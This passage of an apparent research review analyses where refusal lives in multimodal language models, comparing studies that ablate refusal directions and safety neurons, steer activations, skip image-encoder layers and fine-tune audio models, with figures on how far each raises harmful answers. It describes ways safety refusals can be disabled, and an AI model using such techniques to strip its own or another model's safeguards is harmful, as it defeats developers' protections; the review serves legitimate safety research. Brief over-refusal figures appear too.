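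The results provide little evidence about early fusion in the strict sense. CMRM attributes the problem to training the encoder and language model separately, which does not apply to Chameleon or Gemma 4 12B. Both could still have an offset between image and text, and this seems likely in Chameleon because the two occupy separate regions at every layer. ShiftDC's caption comparison and the re-centring in MARS would work on either model, since both methods need only the residual stream at the last position of the prompt. Gemma 4 would be the better model to test first, because its encoder-free 12B version can be compared with the 31B version, which probably had similar safety training. A much smaller offset in the 12B version on the same requests would be the first evidence from steering that shared layers help refusal learned from text extend to images.

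## Experiments that locate refusal in the speech encoder or the language model

The steering experiments with images changed states only inside the language model, so they could not test whether the encoder also contributes to refusal. Foo and Lee tested both components in speech models. They calculated a direction that separates harmful from harmless speech, removed it either where the audio enters the language model or at one layer inside that model, and measured how much the model's tendency to refuse fell.

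### Matched recordings and a measure of the first word

The tests use 588 pairs of recordings in 14 categories of harm. In each pair, a speech synthesiser reads a harmful request from a public collection of safety prompts and a harmless prompt on the same subject. For example, a request to write malware is paired with one about how security teams contain it. Without this matching, the direction might only separate topics, such as malware and cooking, instead of harmful and harmless requests.

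A direction can also reflect quirks of the recordings used to calculate it. Foo and Lee therefore left four categories (drugs, computer crime, biological and chemical harm, and fraud) out of the calculation and measured the effect only on the 238 pairs in those categories. As a second check, they held out 13 of the categories one at a time.

The refusal margin, their measure of how far the first word leans towards openers such as "Sorry" over openers such as "Sure", is

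*G* = log (probability of a refusal opener / probability of a compliance opener)

Qwen2.5-Omni's average margin on the held-out harmful recordings was 6.85. A refusal opener is about 940 times as likely as a compliance opener at that margin, and equally likely at a margin of zero.

Arditi and colleagues took a direction from one layer and removed it at every layer. Foo and Lee instead fitted a separate direction at each site and removed it only there, which shows how much the margin depends on that site.

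### Layer 16 and the projector in Qwen2.5-Omni

The table shows how far the margin changed when the researchers removed the direction at each site.

| Site | Four categories held out | Categories held out in turn |
|---|---|---|
| Projector, one direction | −0.013 | −0.005 |
| Projector, 16 directions together | −0.14 | – |
| Layer 8 | −0.10 | −0.12 |
| Layer 14 | −2.51 | −3.29 |
| Layer 16 | −7.10 | −7.53 |
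| Layer 17 | −9.19 | – |
| Layer 20 | −5.43 | −4.96 |

Removing the direction at layer 16 lowered the average margin from 6.85 to −0.25, making a compliance opener slightly more likely than a refusal opener. Restoring each recording's original coordinate along the direction recovered 95 percent of the drop, and adding the direction to harmless recordings raised their margin by 7.24. Random directions changed the margin by at most 0.02 at any site. However, the sensitive region is wide, since the effect peaks at layer 17 and is still about half as large at layer 26 of 28.

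The projector result is statistically indistinguishable from zero, but the model clearly uses the audio. When Foo and Lee set the encoder's whole output to zero in a small test with 16 recordings, the margin fell by 4.7. A model cannot refuse a request it has not received, so this drop does not show the encoder carries refusal.

The comparison somewhat favours the language model. At the projector, Foo and Lee averaged each recording over time before calculating the direction, which could miss harm because it often depends on how the words in a request combine. At layer 16, the ablation also covers the last position, where the model chooses its first word. Foo and Lee accept that the audio pathway may carry a signal that is nonlinear or spread over many positions. A further test removed a component inside the encoder, but it was uninformative because the encoder's final steps discard all but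 2 to 3 percent of that component anyway. They also ran their probes only on layers of the language model, so it remains unknown from this study whether a monitor could detect harm at the projector.

### A direction that text and speech share

Foo and Lee also gave the language model the same requests as written text, bypassing the speech front end, and computed a direction from them. Removing this text direction at layer 16 while the model processed speech had 0.99 of the effect of removing the speech direction. In the reverse test, removing the speech direction had 0.73 of the effect of removing the text direction on written requests. The two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.76. Removing either one can still have nearly the same effect on speech if the margin hardly depends on the part in which they differ.

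This is the study's best evidence that spoken requests trigger refusal through the same states as written ones, much as *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* found for images. But each recording is a word-for-word reading of a text prompt, so the model may in effect transcribe the speech internally and then treat it as text. If so, refusal would carry over from text only for harm that a transcript captures, not for a threatening tone or a background sound.

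The two directions also come from the same pairs of prompts, so they share any quirks in their phrasing. On 47 reworded recordings, the effect was 0.75 times its size on the original wording, so the exact words cannot explain all of it. But a reworded order is probably still an order, so this check does not control for differences in sentence style between the harmful and harmless prompts.

Finding a shared direction also doesn't show that it was inherited from the original language model. The text direction came from the version inside Qwen2.5-Omni, which could have developed the shared direction while being trained to process audio.

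### The other four models, including one with a frozen backbone

DeSTA2.5's language model is frozen, so anything its weights contribute to refusal was inherited from before the model had any audio input. Removing the direction at layer 20 lowered DeSTA2.5's margin by 6.03, while removing it at the audio interface lowered it by 0.07. But the language model also receives a written transcript of the speech, so harmful words can reach it without passing through the interface that Foo and Lee tested. The small effect at the interface is therefore weaker evidence than the similar result in Qwen2.5-Omni.

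The other models showed the same contrast. Removing the direction changed the margin by only −0.004 at Voxtral's audio connector and by +0.40 at Ultravox's projector. The table gives the effect inside each language model and the share of refusals that the ablation turned into harmful answers.

| Model | Harmful speech refused | Margin before ablation | Change in margin (layer) | Refusals that became harmful answers |
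|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 100% | 6.85 | −7.10 (16) | 75% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 68% | 2.97 | −4.22 (20) | 24% |
| Voxtral | 60% | 4.08 | −5.56 (18) | 49% |
| Ultravox | 83% | 13.12 | −7.69 (20) | 10% |
| DeSTA2.5 | 87% | 8.18 | −6.03 (20) | 0% |

Audio Flamingo 3 and Voxtral initially refused too little to meet the standard Foo and Lee had set in advance. For Audio Flamingo 3, they also had to calculate and test the direction on the same 41 refused prompts, which can inflate the effect. They left out a sixth model, LLaMA-Omni, because it refused almost nothing. That was reasonable for an experiment on where refusal is located, but it means the sample contains only models that still refused some spoken prompts.

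The last column shows that similar changes in margin had very different effects on the answers. Much of the difference may come from the models' starting margins, which would make it a less serious problem for the measure than it looks. Adding the change to the starting margin leaves Qwen2.5-Omni and Voxtral below zero, at about −0.3 and −1.5, but leaves DeSTA at about 2.1 and Ultravox at 5.4, where they would still favour a refusal. These sums are rough because the starting margins and the changes come from separate runs. If they are roughly right, DeSTA's zero means that the ablation was too weak to reverse its refusals, and is little evidence of whether the answers depend on the direction.

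A margin below zero does not guarantee a harmful answer, because a reply can begin with "Here" and then decline. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the sign of the margin matched the judgement of the full answer in 81 percent of 180 cases. For the ablated answers, whose margins were mostly near zero, it matched in only 70 percent.

### How much of the effect is about harm

The layer-16 effect shrank from −7.10 to −1.79 when natural harmless prompts replaced the templates. Foo and Lee had counted a layer as part of the causal band if its effect was at least 3.55 in magnitude, so layer 16 no longer qualifies with natural prompts. The order of the layers stayed the same, with an effect of only −0.03 at layer 8. Phrasing is also unlikely to explain the near-zero result at the projector, because a difference in phrasing would be expected to add to the effect there.

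Another control makes the smaller figure harder to interpret. Foo and Lee split harmless prompts into two groups in eight different ways and calculated a direction from each split, so none of the directions reflected a contrast in harm. Removing these directions changed the margin by 0.47 on average, but by 1.89 in the most extreme split, which is more than the 1.79 that remained with natural prompts. The average still supports a real effect, but the evidence that layer 16 responds to harm, and not to how people phrase requests, is much weaker than the headline figure suggests. Foo and Lee therefore call the direction "refusal-linked" rather than a harm direction. The contrast between layer 16 and the projector held for three other synthetic voices, but they did not test human recordings.

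The templates probably also made it easier for probes to separate the two kinds of recording at layers where ablation did little. Even without the templates, there is reason to expect this separation. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) compared text models before and after instruction training and found that a probe could separate harmful from harmless prompts even before training. After training, the models wrote a stronger and more specific refusal signal into the residual stream. *HARC* (2026) found that the directions for harm and refusal separate at certain layers in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Ultravox and DeSTA use a Llama 3.1 backbone, while Qwen2.5-Omni and Audio Flamingo 3 use Qwen2.5-7B. A direction fitted to harmful and harmless prompts may therefore mix the two signals in different proportions from layer to layer.

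### Changing the language model while the encoder stays fixed

Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026), in *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, trained only the language model in three speech systems on harmless spoken questions, keeping the audio encoders frozen. Harmful answers rose from 5 percent to as much as 87 percent in Kimi-Audio, depending on the training recordings. Because the encoder's output for each recording stayed the same, changes in the language model alone were enough to sharply reduce refusal.

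In Audio Flamingo 3, the average coordinate along the refusal direction at layer 26 fell from about 186 to about 8 after one such run, while harmful answers rose from 8 to 32 percent. Training on transcripts of the same recordings largely preserved the signal. The signal reportedly collapsed in Qwen2.5-Omni too, but the refusal direction for that model is much less reliable because the original model answered only one of the 520 harmful requests, so the average for answered requests comes from a single example.

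Roh and colleagues conclude that the trained models still recognise harm and have only stopped refusing. The frozen encoder is only partial evidence for this, because a speech encoder may do little more than register the words, and the language model may have to work out that the request is harmful. *AEGIS* (Liao, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) looked for this recognition inside the language model. In six speech models, probes could distinguish harmless recordings from harmful ones that the model had answered, most clearly in the middle and late layers, but the probability of refusal words stayed near zero throughout. The harmful recordings included distorted audio and conversations between several speakers, so the probes may have used differences in sound as well as harm.

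The same researchers then froze the original weights and trained small additions to the late layers, which a detector in a middle layer switches on. Unsafe answers fell from 17.9 to 0.4 percent on average, or to 2.6 percent on types of test left out of training. Refusals of harmless requests rose by 6.3 percentage points. Refusal could therefore be repaired without changing the encoder, but this does not show that the original fault lay in the late layers.

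### SARSteer and directions taken from speech

Lin, Li and colleagues (*SARSteer*, 2026) seem to contradict Foo and Lee. They report that directions taken from harmful and safe speech fail to steer speech models, but directions taken from text succeed. Their pairs match closely in wording. For example, a request for a fake bank statement becomes a request for an official one. They used 100 pairs to calculate the directions and 250 others for testing.

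They tried two directions computed from speech. The first is the average state for safe speech minus the average for harmful speech. The second uses only harmful speech, and is the average state for requests the model refused minus the average for those it answered. They added each direction to the model's states while it wrote its answer. The table gives the share of harmful requests that received harmful answers.

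| Model | No steering | Safe minus harmful | Refused minus answered | SARSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 51.6% | 84.0% | 90.8% | 10.8% |
| Kimi-Audio | 15.6% | 72.4% | 30.7% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 42.0% | 58.8% | 52.3% | 31.2% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 7.2% | 62.8% | 15.2% | 5.2% |
| Voxtral Mini | 34.0% | 50.8% | 26.8% | 30.0% |

The sign of the first speech direction explains its effect better than noise, which is how Lin and colleagues describe the speech directions. Foo and Lee's direction runs from harmless to harmful, and adding it raised the refusal margin. The first speech direction, safe minus harmful, runs the opposite way, so adding it should make a harmful request look harmless and get an answer, as happened in all five models. In Qwen2.5-Omni, it lowered refusals of harmful speech from 44 to 2 percent (calculated from the paper's balanced scores). A direction that nearly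 eliminates refusal is hardly noise, and the result agrees with Foo and Lee's ablation in the same model. Repeating the experiment with the sign reversed would be a simple way to check this explanation.

The sign does not explain the results for the second direction, which should have increased refusals but reduced harmful answers only in Voxtral. The data may be part of the reason. If Qwen3-Omni answered about 7 percent of the 100 requests used to calculate the direction, as it did in the test, one of the two averages comes from about seven recordings. Both groups also consist of harmful requests, so the direction may pick up the topics a model happens to refuse. Scarce data is a weaker explanation for Qwen2-Audio, which answered about half of the test requests and still got much worse.

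The measures also differ. Foo and Lee mostly looked at the first word, whereas Lin and colleagues judged whole answers, and a push that changes the start of an answer may not control the rest. But the first direction also had a large effect on whole answers, so the difference in measures cannot explain the apparent conflict in that case.

Lin and colleagues blame the wide separation between harmful and safe speech inside the model. They report a CKA similarity of 0.06 between the two kinds of speech, compared with 0.67 for the written versions. But CKA cannot measure how far apart two groups lie, as the fire example showed. And Foo and Lee's direction had a large effect despite near-perfect separability.

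The term "text-derived" is also misleading for the SARSteer direction. SARSteer runs the harmful recordings with and without a written refusal sentence added to the prompt, then subtracts one average from the other. The direction therefore captures how the sentence changes a state that already contains speech. Foo and Lee's text direction comes from written requests alone, so its transfer to speech is better evidence about inheritance. SARSteer also removes the parts of its direction that vary most among safe recordings, so that the model refuses fewer harmless requests.

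SARSteer reduced harmful answers in all five models, though the gains in Qwen3-Omni and Voxtral were small. In the three newer models, refusals of safe requests stayed at or below 1.6 percent. When Liao and colleagues rebuilt the method for Qwen2-Audio with their own training data, it lowered unsafe answers on all three of their tests, but refusals of harmless requests that merely sound dangerous rose by 41.6 points. The direction clearly pushes models towards refusal, but how well it separates harmful requests from safe ones seems to depend on the data.

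### Skipping layers in an image encoder

Image encoders appear to play a larger role. In *Layer-wise Alignment*, Bachu, Shayegani and colleagues (2025) fed the language model output from earlier encoder layers than the one used in training. Their main tests paired harmful text with harmless images in LLaVA-1.5. On 100 such prompts, the share of harmful answers averaged 75 percent with output from the first third of the encoder, 70 percent with the middle third and 49 percent with the last third.

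Because the images were harmless, the encoder had no harm to recognise, and the harmful text reached the language model without passing through the encoder. Only the image vectors accompanying the text changed. Bachu and colleagues argue that these vectors were unfamiliar to the language model and not covered by its safety training. Accuracy on ordinary questions about pictures is consistent with this explanation: it was 74 percent with the last third of the encoder's layers, 47 percent with the middle third and 25 percent with the first.

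The encoder can therefore weaken refusal without being its source, which fits the earlier results with blank images. Replacing the image vectors with noise of the same size would show whether this effect is specific to the intermediate layers or occurs with any unfamiliar input.

The researchers' remedy also changed the language model, which they trained to give safer answers with output from the encoder layers they had skipped to, while the encoder and projector stayed frozen. The average share of harmful answers fell from 65 to 38 percent on the same prompts and from 51 to 11 percent on another test, with almost no loss of accuracy on picture questions. The language model could thus learn to refuse despite the unusual vectors. Training the projector to make those vectors more like the ones the language model was trained on might have worked as well, so this result doesn't show that any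 one part was at fault.

The size of the original effect is less certain than its direction. *Unfair Alignment* (Bachu, Shayegani and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, reports harmful-answer rates of 50, 47 and 21 percent for the three groups of layers in LLaVA-1.5. Its toxicity scores match those in the later paper, which suggests that the answers were the same and only the judgement of harm changed. In Llama 3.2-Vision, the rates were much lower, at 14 percent for the early layers and about 1 percent for the rest. The researchers suggest that this is because Llama's safety training covered images while LLaVA's covered only text. But Llama also has a different language model and receives images through cross-attention, so comparing these two models is not enough to isolate the cause.

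All of these systems have a separate encoder that researchers can freeze, silence or bypass. Gemma 4 12B has none, but its first 12 layers behave much like one. Researchers could apply Foo and Lee's test by treating those layers as the front end and removing a direction at the audio positions, first in those layers and then in the later ones. If removing it in the early layers had almost no effect on refusal, this early-fusion model would separate audio processing from refusal much as the late-fusion models do, even though audio and text share its weights from the first layer.

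## Experiments that switch off text and image safety neurons

Removing a direction from the residual stream cannot show whether refusal depends on a few units of the network or many, because a direction combines thousands of numbers. Li and colleagues looked for the individual units in each of the ten vision-language models from their behavioural tests. They searched once with harmful text and once with harmful pictures, then switched off the units each search had found. If text and pictures trigger refusal through the same units, the two searches should find many of the same ones, and switching off either set should weaken refusal of both kinds of input.

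The text searches found dozens of units per model, but the picture searches found almost none. Several other studies report a set of units shared across text, images and sound. Much of this apparent conflict comes from how each team chose its units.

### Finding the units

A unit here is a single number that a layer computes, either in its feed-forward part or at its attention output. Li and colleagues used the probes introduced earlier to narrow the roughly one million units in each model to about two thousand candidates.

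They then set each candidate unit, one at a time, to its average activation on safe inputs and checked whether this lowered the probability of a refusal opener more than doing the same to control units.

Suppose a unit's activation averages 0.2 on safe requests and rises to 3.1 on a harmful one. Setting it back to 0.2 lowers the probability of a refusal opener by 0.030. Doing the same to control units lowers that probability by 0.002 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.004. The unit's effect is seven standard deviations above the control average, so the researchers would count the unit as a safety neuron.

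When a network loses a unit, other units often compensate. To find these backup units, Li and colleagues held the confirmed units at their safe averages and repeated the whole search, for three rounds in all. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the three rounds confirmed 76, 22 and 7 text units. Across the ten models, the first round found only 38 to 78 percent of the final text set.

The search for image safety neurons followed the same steps as the text search, using 2,417 harmful images, each paired with the neutral query. It also covered one more type of unit, which gave it more chances to find such neurons.

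### What happened when they switched the units off

The text searches found between 48 and 130 safety neurons per model, less than 0.01 percent of all units. The picture searches found between 0 and 9. The table shows how much the refusal rate changed, in percentage points, when the researchers ablated each set of neurons. The columns for harmful requests show averages over all eight image conditions of the behavioural tests. The group averages are calculated from the paper's figures.

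| Model | Text / visual neurons | Harmful request, text set ablated | Harmful request, visual set ablated | Neutral query and harmful picture, text set ablated | Neutral query and harmful picture, visual set ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 105 / 1 | −72.0 | +6.4 | −24.5 | +6.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 48 / 4 | −87.0 | −0.8 | −26.3 | +24.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 92 / 3 | −11.1 | +1.1 | −14.5 | +7.0 |
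| Qwen3-VL-32B | 73 / 1 | −27.0 | +0.6 | −25.6 | +5.6 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 82 / 5 | −43.1 | +0.6 | −13.6 | −2.1 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 77 / 9 | −48.9 | −0.8 | −24.3 | −6.9 |
| **Adapted, average** | 80 / 4 | −48.2 | +1.2 | −21.5 | +5.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100 / 9 | −8.0 | −0.6 | −32.7 | +1.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | 130 / 8 | −40.0 | −1.4 | −9.2 | +5.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 123 / 0 | −26.7 | – | −26.4 | – |
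| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 51 / 0 | −65.0 | – | +0.2 | – |
| **Native, average** | 101 / 4 | −34.9 | −1.0 | −17.0 | +3.4 |

For direct harmful requests, ablating the text set lowered refusal by 43 points on average across the ten models. Ablating the visual set changed refusal by about 1 point, in no consistent direction. Ablating either set barely affected general ability, changing scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, by at most 0.3 points in the seven models tested.

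The results for harmful pictures are more informative about whether text and images share safety units, because the accompanying query is harmless. Ablating units found with text lowered refusal by 20 points on average, so refusals that a picture triggers depend partly on units that also serve text. Ablating the visual set did not have this effect. In Qwen3-VL-2B, it raised refusal from 56 to 80 percent, although the search had selected those four units because each one promoted refusal.

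The comparison is uneven, since it sets roughly 88 units against roughly 4, and the results include no ablation of a random set as large as the text set. The low visual counts also don't mean that few units matter for pictures. In Gemma-4-31B, the picture search confirmed nothing, but ablating 123 text units cut refusal of harmful pictures from 89 to 63 percent. So units that matter for pictures exist in Gemma, and the picture search missed them. It tests units individually, and would overlook a group whose members each have too small an effect to stand out from the controls. (GLM's zero is uninformative, because the model refused only about 6 percent of the pictures used in the search.)

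### Visual neurons that worked only on familiar pictures

On held-out pictures from the collections used in the search, ablating the visual neurons lowered refusal by a median of 17 points across the eight models that had them. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which had only one, the drop was 40 points. The median was close to the 18-point drop from ablating the text neurons, measured on held-out text from their own search. On pictures from other sources, the effect of ablating the visual neurons mostly disappeared, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B's refusal rate did not change.

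Li and colleagues suggest that these visual neurons respond to surface features of the pictures used to find them. That is plausible, since 82.5 percent of the pictures came from one collection, BeaverTails-V. The harmful text came in equal parts from three collections. More varied pictures might have led to visual neurons that transfer better, so some of the asymmetry may come from the data.

The text evaluation also had an advantage, because HarmBench supplied a third of the harmful text used to find the neurons and about a fifth of the harmful intents in the later tests, so some requests may appear in both. Ablating the text neurons lowered refusal in every model on Do-Not-Answer, a separate collection of risky questions, but only by 2 to 21 points. The effect therefore carries over to new requests, though probably less strongly than the 43-point average suggests.

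### Five directions for text and fifty for pictures

Li and colleagues also measured how many directions carry each kind of safety signal. They used generalised eigenvalue decomposition to rank directions by how well they separate harmful from safe states, then ablated increasing numbers of these directions at once. If five directions carry the signal, ablating more than five should have little further effect. The table shows how many percentage points the refusal rate fell in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the only model in which they also ablated random directions as a control. They identified refusals by stock phrases.

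| Directions removed | Text | Text, random control | Pictures | Pictures, random control | Pictures, beyond control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 30 | 5 | 25 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 33 | 11 | 22 |
| 10 | 6 | 1 | 40 | 13 | 27 |
| 20 | 6 | 2 | 37 | 15 | 22 |
| 50 | 6 | 3 | 53 | 25 | 28 |
| 100 | 7 | 3 | 43 | 16 | 27 |

The effect on text levels off at about five directions, while the effect on images keeps growing up to fifty directions. The researchers conclude that text safety is concentrated and visual safety is spread out. They add that the contrast remains after comparison with the random control, because the effect on images exceeds the control's by 22 points at five directions and by 28 at fifty.

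The first row undermines that argument, because one direction produces 25 of those 28 points and the later figures show no clear trend. Most of the growth between one and fifty directions also occurs with random directions. So in this model, a single direction accounts for nearly all of the visual effect that is specific to harm.

The other three models with measurable results show growth from 7 to 42 points, 4 to 19 and 13 to 22 as the number of directions rises from five to fifty. This may reflect a more widely spread visual signal, but without random controls we can't tell how much of the growth any fifty directions would have produced.

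The effect of removing text directions stops growing at five because it is small, not because five directions contain most of what makes the model refuse. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, removing a hundred caused a drop of only 7 points. Directions that separate harmful from harmless text evidently need not drive refusal, as Foo and Lee also found at early layers of speech models. GLM is an exception, with a 48-point drop from removing five text directions.

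### Losing the decision or only the apology

A unit may control whether a model refuses or merely how it words a refusal. To tell which, Li and colleagues divided the fall in refusals, as judged by GPT-4o, by the fall in stock refusal phrases. A ratio near 1 means the model lost real refusals along with the phrases, and a ratio near 0 means it mostly lost the phrases.

On the 472 harmful intents in plain text, the ratio ranged from 0.09 in Qwen3.5-9B to 1.88 in GLM. It also varied with the requests used. Gemma-4-31B scored 0.97 on these intents but 0.09 on Do-Not-Answer, where stock phrases fell by 23.5 points and judged refusals by only 2. The same units can therefore appear to affect the decision to refuse in one test and the wording of the refusal in another.

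The search is biased towards units that affect wording, because it confirms each unit by its effect on the first word of the answer. This bias affects the main ablation results less, since they are based on GPT-4o's judgements. The results for directions are based only on stock phrases, so they could all reflect wording.

Ablating Qwen3.5-9B's text safety neurons lowered its judged refusals of harmful requests by only 8 points, but lowered its refusals of harmful pictures by 33. Neurons that seem to affect only the wording of refusals on text can therefore still affect whether the model refuses a picture. This may be because an explicit request gives the model more routes to a refusal than a picture with a neutral query does.

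### The asymmetry in adapted and native models

Both groups in the first table have many text safety neurons and few image ones, and ablating the text set has a much larger effect. Searches for neurons that respond to harm in images found an average of four per model in each group, although training on images from the start might have been expected to produce more.

The remaining differences are too unstable to interpret. Ablating the text set lowered refusal of harmful requests by an average of 48 points in adapted models and 35 in native ones, but the drops ranged from 11 to 87 points within the adapted group and from 8 to 65 within the native group. For harmful pictures, refusal fell by 21 points in adapted models and 17 in native ones. Without GLM, which refused few harmful pictures even before ablation, the native average becomes 23. The native group also counts Qwen3.5-9B twice, in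 two versions that reacted very differently.

This is the closest available evidence on whether a model's design affects where refusal is located, and it suggests that training on images earlier does not remove the asymmetry. Li and colleagues conclude that the gap is not just an artefact of how developers add vision. That conclusion is reasonable for the neuron counts, but the results for directions cannot support it because all four models with visual measurements are adapted Qwen models.

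The results also do not compare early with late fusion, because the native group does not represent early fusion in the strict sense. All ten models also process image and text tokens in one shared backbone, and the researchers ablated units only in that backbone. If the developers of all ten trained refusal mainly on text, that would explain the asymmetry in both groups even if architecture played no role.

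### SafeNexus and units common to three kinds of input

Yu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *SafeNexus*, searched for units that protect a model against harmful inputs in any modality. They scored each feed-forward unit by multiplying its average activity on harmful inputs by the size of its output weights to the residual stream. They kept the highest-scoring units in each layer and discarded any that also scored highly on harmless inputs. They repeated this for text, for text with images and for text with audio, and called the units common to all three lists "modality-universal".

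Masking the common set (setting its activity to zero) raised the share of harmful prompts that received an unsafe answer from 29.1 to 45.2 percent in Qwen2.5-Omni. In VITA-1.5, another model that takes images and sound, this attack success rate rose from 27.7 to 46.5 percent. Masking the same number of random units in the same layers raised it by at most about 1 percentage point. Scores on a general test of questions about images and sound barely changed. The common set as a whole therefore contributes to safety in both models.

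Yu and colleagues also masked the full image list, but they don't compare the result with masking only the common units. On one test with images, masking the full list raised attack success by 29.4 points in Qwen2.5-Omni and 17.7 points in VITA-1.5. Masking only the common units raised it by 22.4 and 16.8 points, which is about three quarters of the full list's effect in Qwen2.5-Omni and 95 percent in VITA-1.5. Image units outside the common set seem to add little, which agrees with Li and colleagues, who found no separate set for pictures.

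The overlap is weaker evidence of sharing because the researchers added a written instruction to every harmful input in the search, but not to the harmless ones. The instruction called the request harmful and told the model to refuse. A unit that responds to this instruction would be active for harmful text, images and audio, and would pass the comparison with harmless inputs. It would therefore end up in the common set even if it never responded to anything in a picture.

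Yu and colleagues explain that they added the instruction to activate the model's defences, which jailbreak prompts often suppress, and left it off harmless inputs because it would have activated the same defences there. This makes sense for finding units that take part in refusing, but it puts the same text into all three searches, which is a problem for measuring overlap between modalities.

Masking units that respond only to text could also have raised attack success in both main benchmarks. Half of the prompts in the image test just described carry their harm mainly in the text. The images in the other benchmark include rendered words, which cause text leakage.

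### Overlap across languages and kinds of risk

*Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (Shi, Shen and colleagues, 2026) applies the same approach to ten languages. Within one language, the safety units for harm carried mainly by images and those for harm carried mainly by text had a high overlap of 70 to 80 percent. The overlap between languages was lower, at about 30 to 60 percent, with French, Spanish and German near the top of the range and Chinese sharing least with the European languages. The paper describes the overlap across both languages and kinds of risk as moderate.

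These figures come from Qwen3-VL-8B, one of the models in which Li and colleagues found many more text neurons (92) than visual ones (3). Masking the selected units raised attack success from 31 to 51 percent when the harm was mainly in the image, and from 20 to 58 percent when it was mainly in the text. The increase was nearly twice as large for text, much as in Li and colleagues' ablations. But the search again used a prompt stating that the input was harmful and that the model must refuse, so the 70 to 80 percent may be inflated in the same way as the overlap in *SafeNexus*.

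*One Anchor for All* (Shi, Shen and colleagues, 2026) examines units in Qwen3-VL-8B that respond both to an unsafe image with safe text and to a safe image with unsafe text. Masking the units common to English and at least one other language raised attack success from 31 to 50 percent for image harm and from 20 to 51 percent for text harm. Masking the rest, which were specific to one language, raised it only to 35 and 26 percent, respectively. The two sets may differ in size, and neither contains units that respond to image harm alone.

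Text-only models show how much the importance of an overlap depends on the method of selection. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Transfers Safety?*, ranked attention units by how much the model's output changed without them, and then took those that English shared with each other language. Masking the shared units raised attack success by 6 to 12 points, compared with 26 to 37 for each language's full set. The paper calls the two effects comparable, but the shared units produced only about a sixth of the full effect in Llama 3.1 and just over a third in Qwen3. (The averages cover slightly different languages.)

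In *Safety Kernel*, Xie, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied the same two models but chose feed-forward units by how much their activity differed between unsafe and safe prompts. Masking the units common to six languages produced about 90 percent of the full effect. Xie and colleagues used masking because, as they point out, consistent selection across languages does not by itself show that units have a function.

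*When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) looked at larger patterns of activity, called features, and found less sharing between languages. Safety features were almost entirely specific to one language in the early layers and overlapped more in the middle layers. In the late layers, where the safety signal was strongest, English shared very few features with other languages. These results are hard to reconcile with a common English-based core throughout the network.

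*SafeNexus* and the four neuron studies of languages come from overlapping teams that use similar methods, so their agreement is weaker evidence than five independent results would be.

### How far the findings conflict

Li and colleagues and Yu and colleagues (*SafeNexus*) agree on the most important point, that units selected with text also affect refusal when the harm comes in another modality. Li and colleagues show this by ablating the text-selected units and testing on harmful pictures. Yu and colleagues show it by masking a common set that, by construction, contains only units from the text list.

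That construction also limits what an intersection can show. Suppose a search finds 100 units for text and 100 for images, with 40 in both sets. Masking those 40 units tests whether some text units matter for images. It leaves the other 60 image units untouched, so it cannot show whether the model has a separate mechanism for images. Li and colleagues' account predicts a large effect from masking the shared units.

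The remaining disagreement is about how many units respond to harmful images. Li and colleagues confirmed 3 in Qwen3-VL-8B, while an overlap of 70 to 80 percent implies image and text lists of broadly similar length. One method selects units by activity, which can include units that have no influence on refusal. The other selects them by individual causal effect, which excludes those units but also misses units that matter only as a group, as happened with Gemma. The number of units that affect refusal of harmful images probably lies between the two counts.

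Selecting units by activity also makes the random controls harder to interpret. The chosen units are unusually active on harmful inputs, so setting them to zero removes more activity from the network than zeroing random units does. The general tests would not detect this difference, because the researchers excluded units that are highly active on harmless inputs. Random units matched for activity on harmful prompts would be a fairer control. Li and colleagues reduce the disturbance by replacing activity with safe averages, but they would need to test a random set of equal size to rule out the disturbance as an explanation.

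A direct test would mask only the image units that are absent from the text list. Researchers would need to select those units without using a written warning, then test the masked model on pictures that contain no words, paired with the neutral query. If attack success barely rose, refusal of harmful images would depend mainly on units that text also uses. If it rose as much as it does when the common set is masked, images would have a substantial separate route to refusal that Li and colleagues' search could not find.

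## Training experiments on whether text safety carries over

Ablation shows which parts of a trained model refusal depends on, but not whether new safety training in text would carry over to images. Researchers can test this directly by training a model on text alone and then giving it images or speech. Several groups have done this with late-fusion models. In some studies the text training works almost completely on these inputs, and in others it hardly helps. Much of the disagreement comes from where the harmful content appears in the test prompts.

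### Unlearning from text alone

In *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*, Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024) trained two versions of LLaVA on written requests and then tested them with images. They froze the encoder and projector and changed only the language model. They reasoned that every input ends up in the language model, so a language model that has stopped writing harmful answers should not write them in response to a picture either.

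Their method, called unlearning, minimises a loss with three parts:

*L* = −0.5 *L*(harmful answer) + *L*(refusal) + drift

The first part is the usual prediction loss on a harmful answer. Because of the minus sign, training raises this loss and makes the answer less likely. Training lowers the second part, which is the loss on a stock refusal of the same request. Drift measures how far the model's predictions on ordinary questions have moved from the original model's.

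The table shows how often Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, labelled LLaVA-1.5-7B's answers unsafe on two sets of prompts that combine images and text.

| Training | First collection | Second collection | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 38% | – |
| Unlearning, text only | 8% | 2% | 2.2 hours |
| Unlearning, narrow image-text data | 28% | 21% | 14.7 hours |
| Fine-tuning, narrow image-text data | 61% | 38% | 13.7 hours |
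| Fine-tuning, varied image-text data | 8% | 7% | 14.3 hours |

Chakraborty and colleagues' table only partly supports their conclusion that image-text data requires more compute and brings no benefit. Their image-text unlearning used a small dataset with only one kind of prompt, while the text covered many kinds of harm. Fine-tuning on varied image-text data did almost as well as text unlearning, so the breadth of the data may matter more than its modality, as the researchers suggest. They did not try unlearning with varied image-text data, which would have been the fair comparison.

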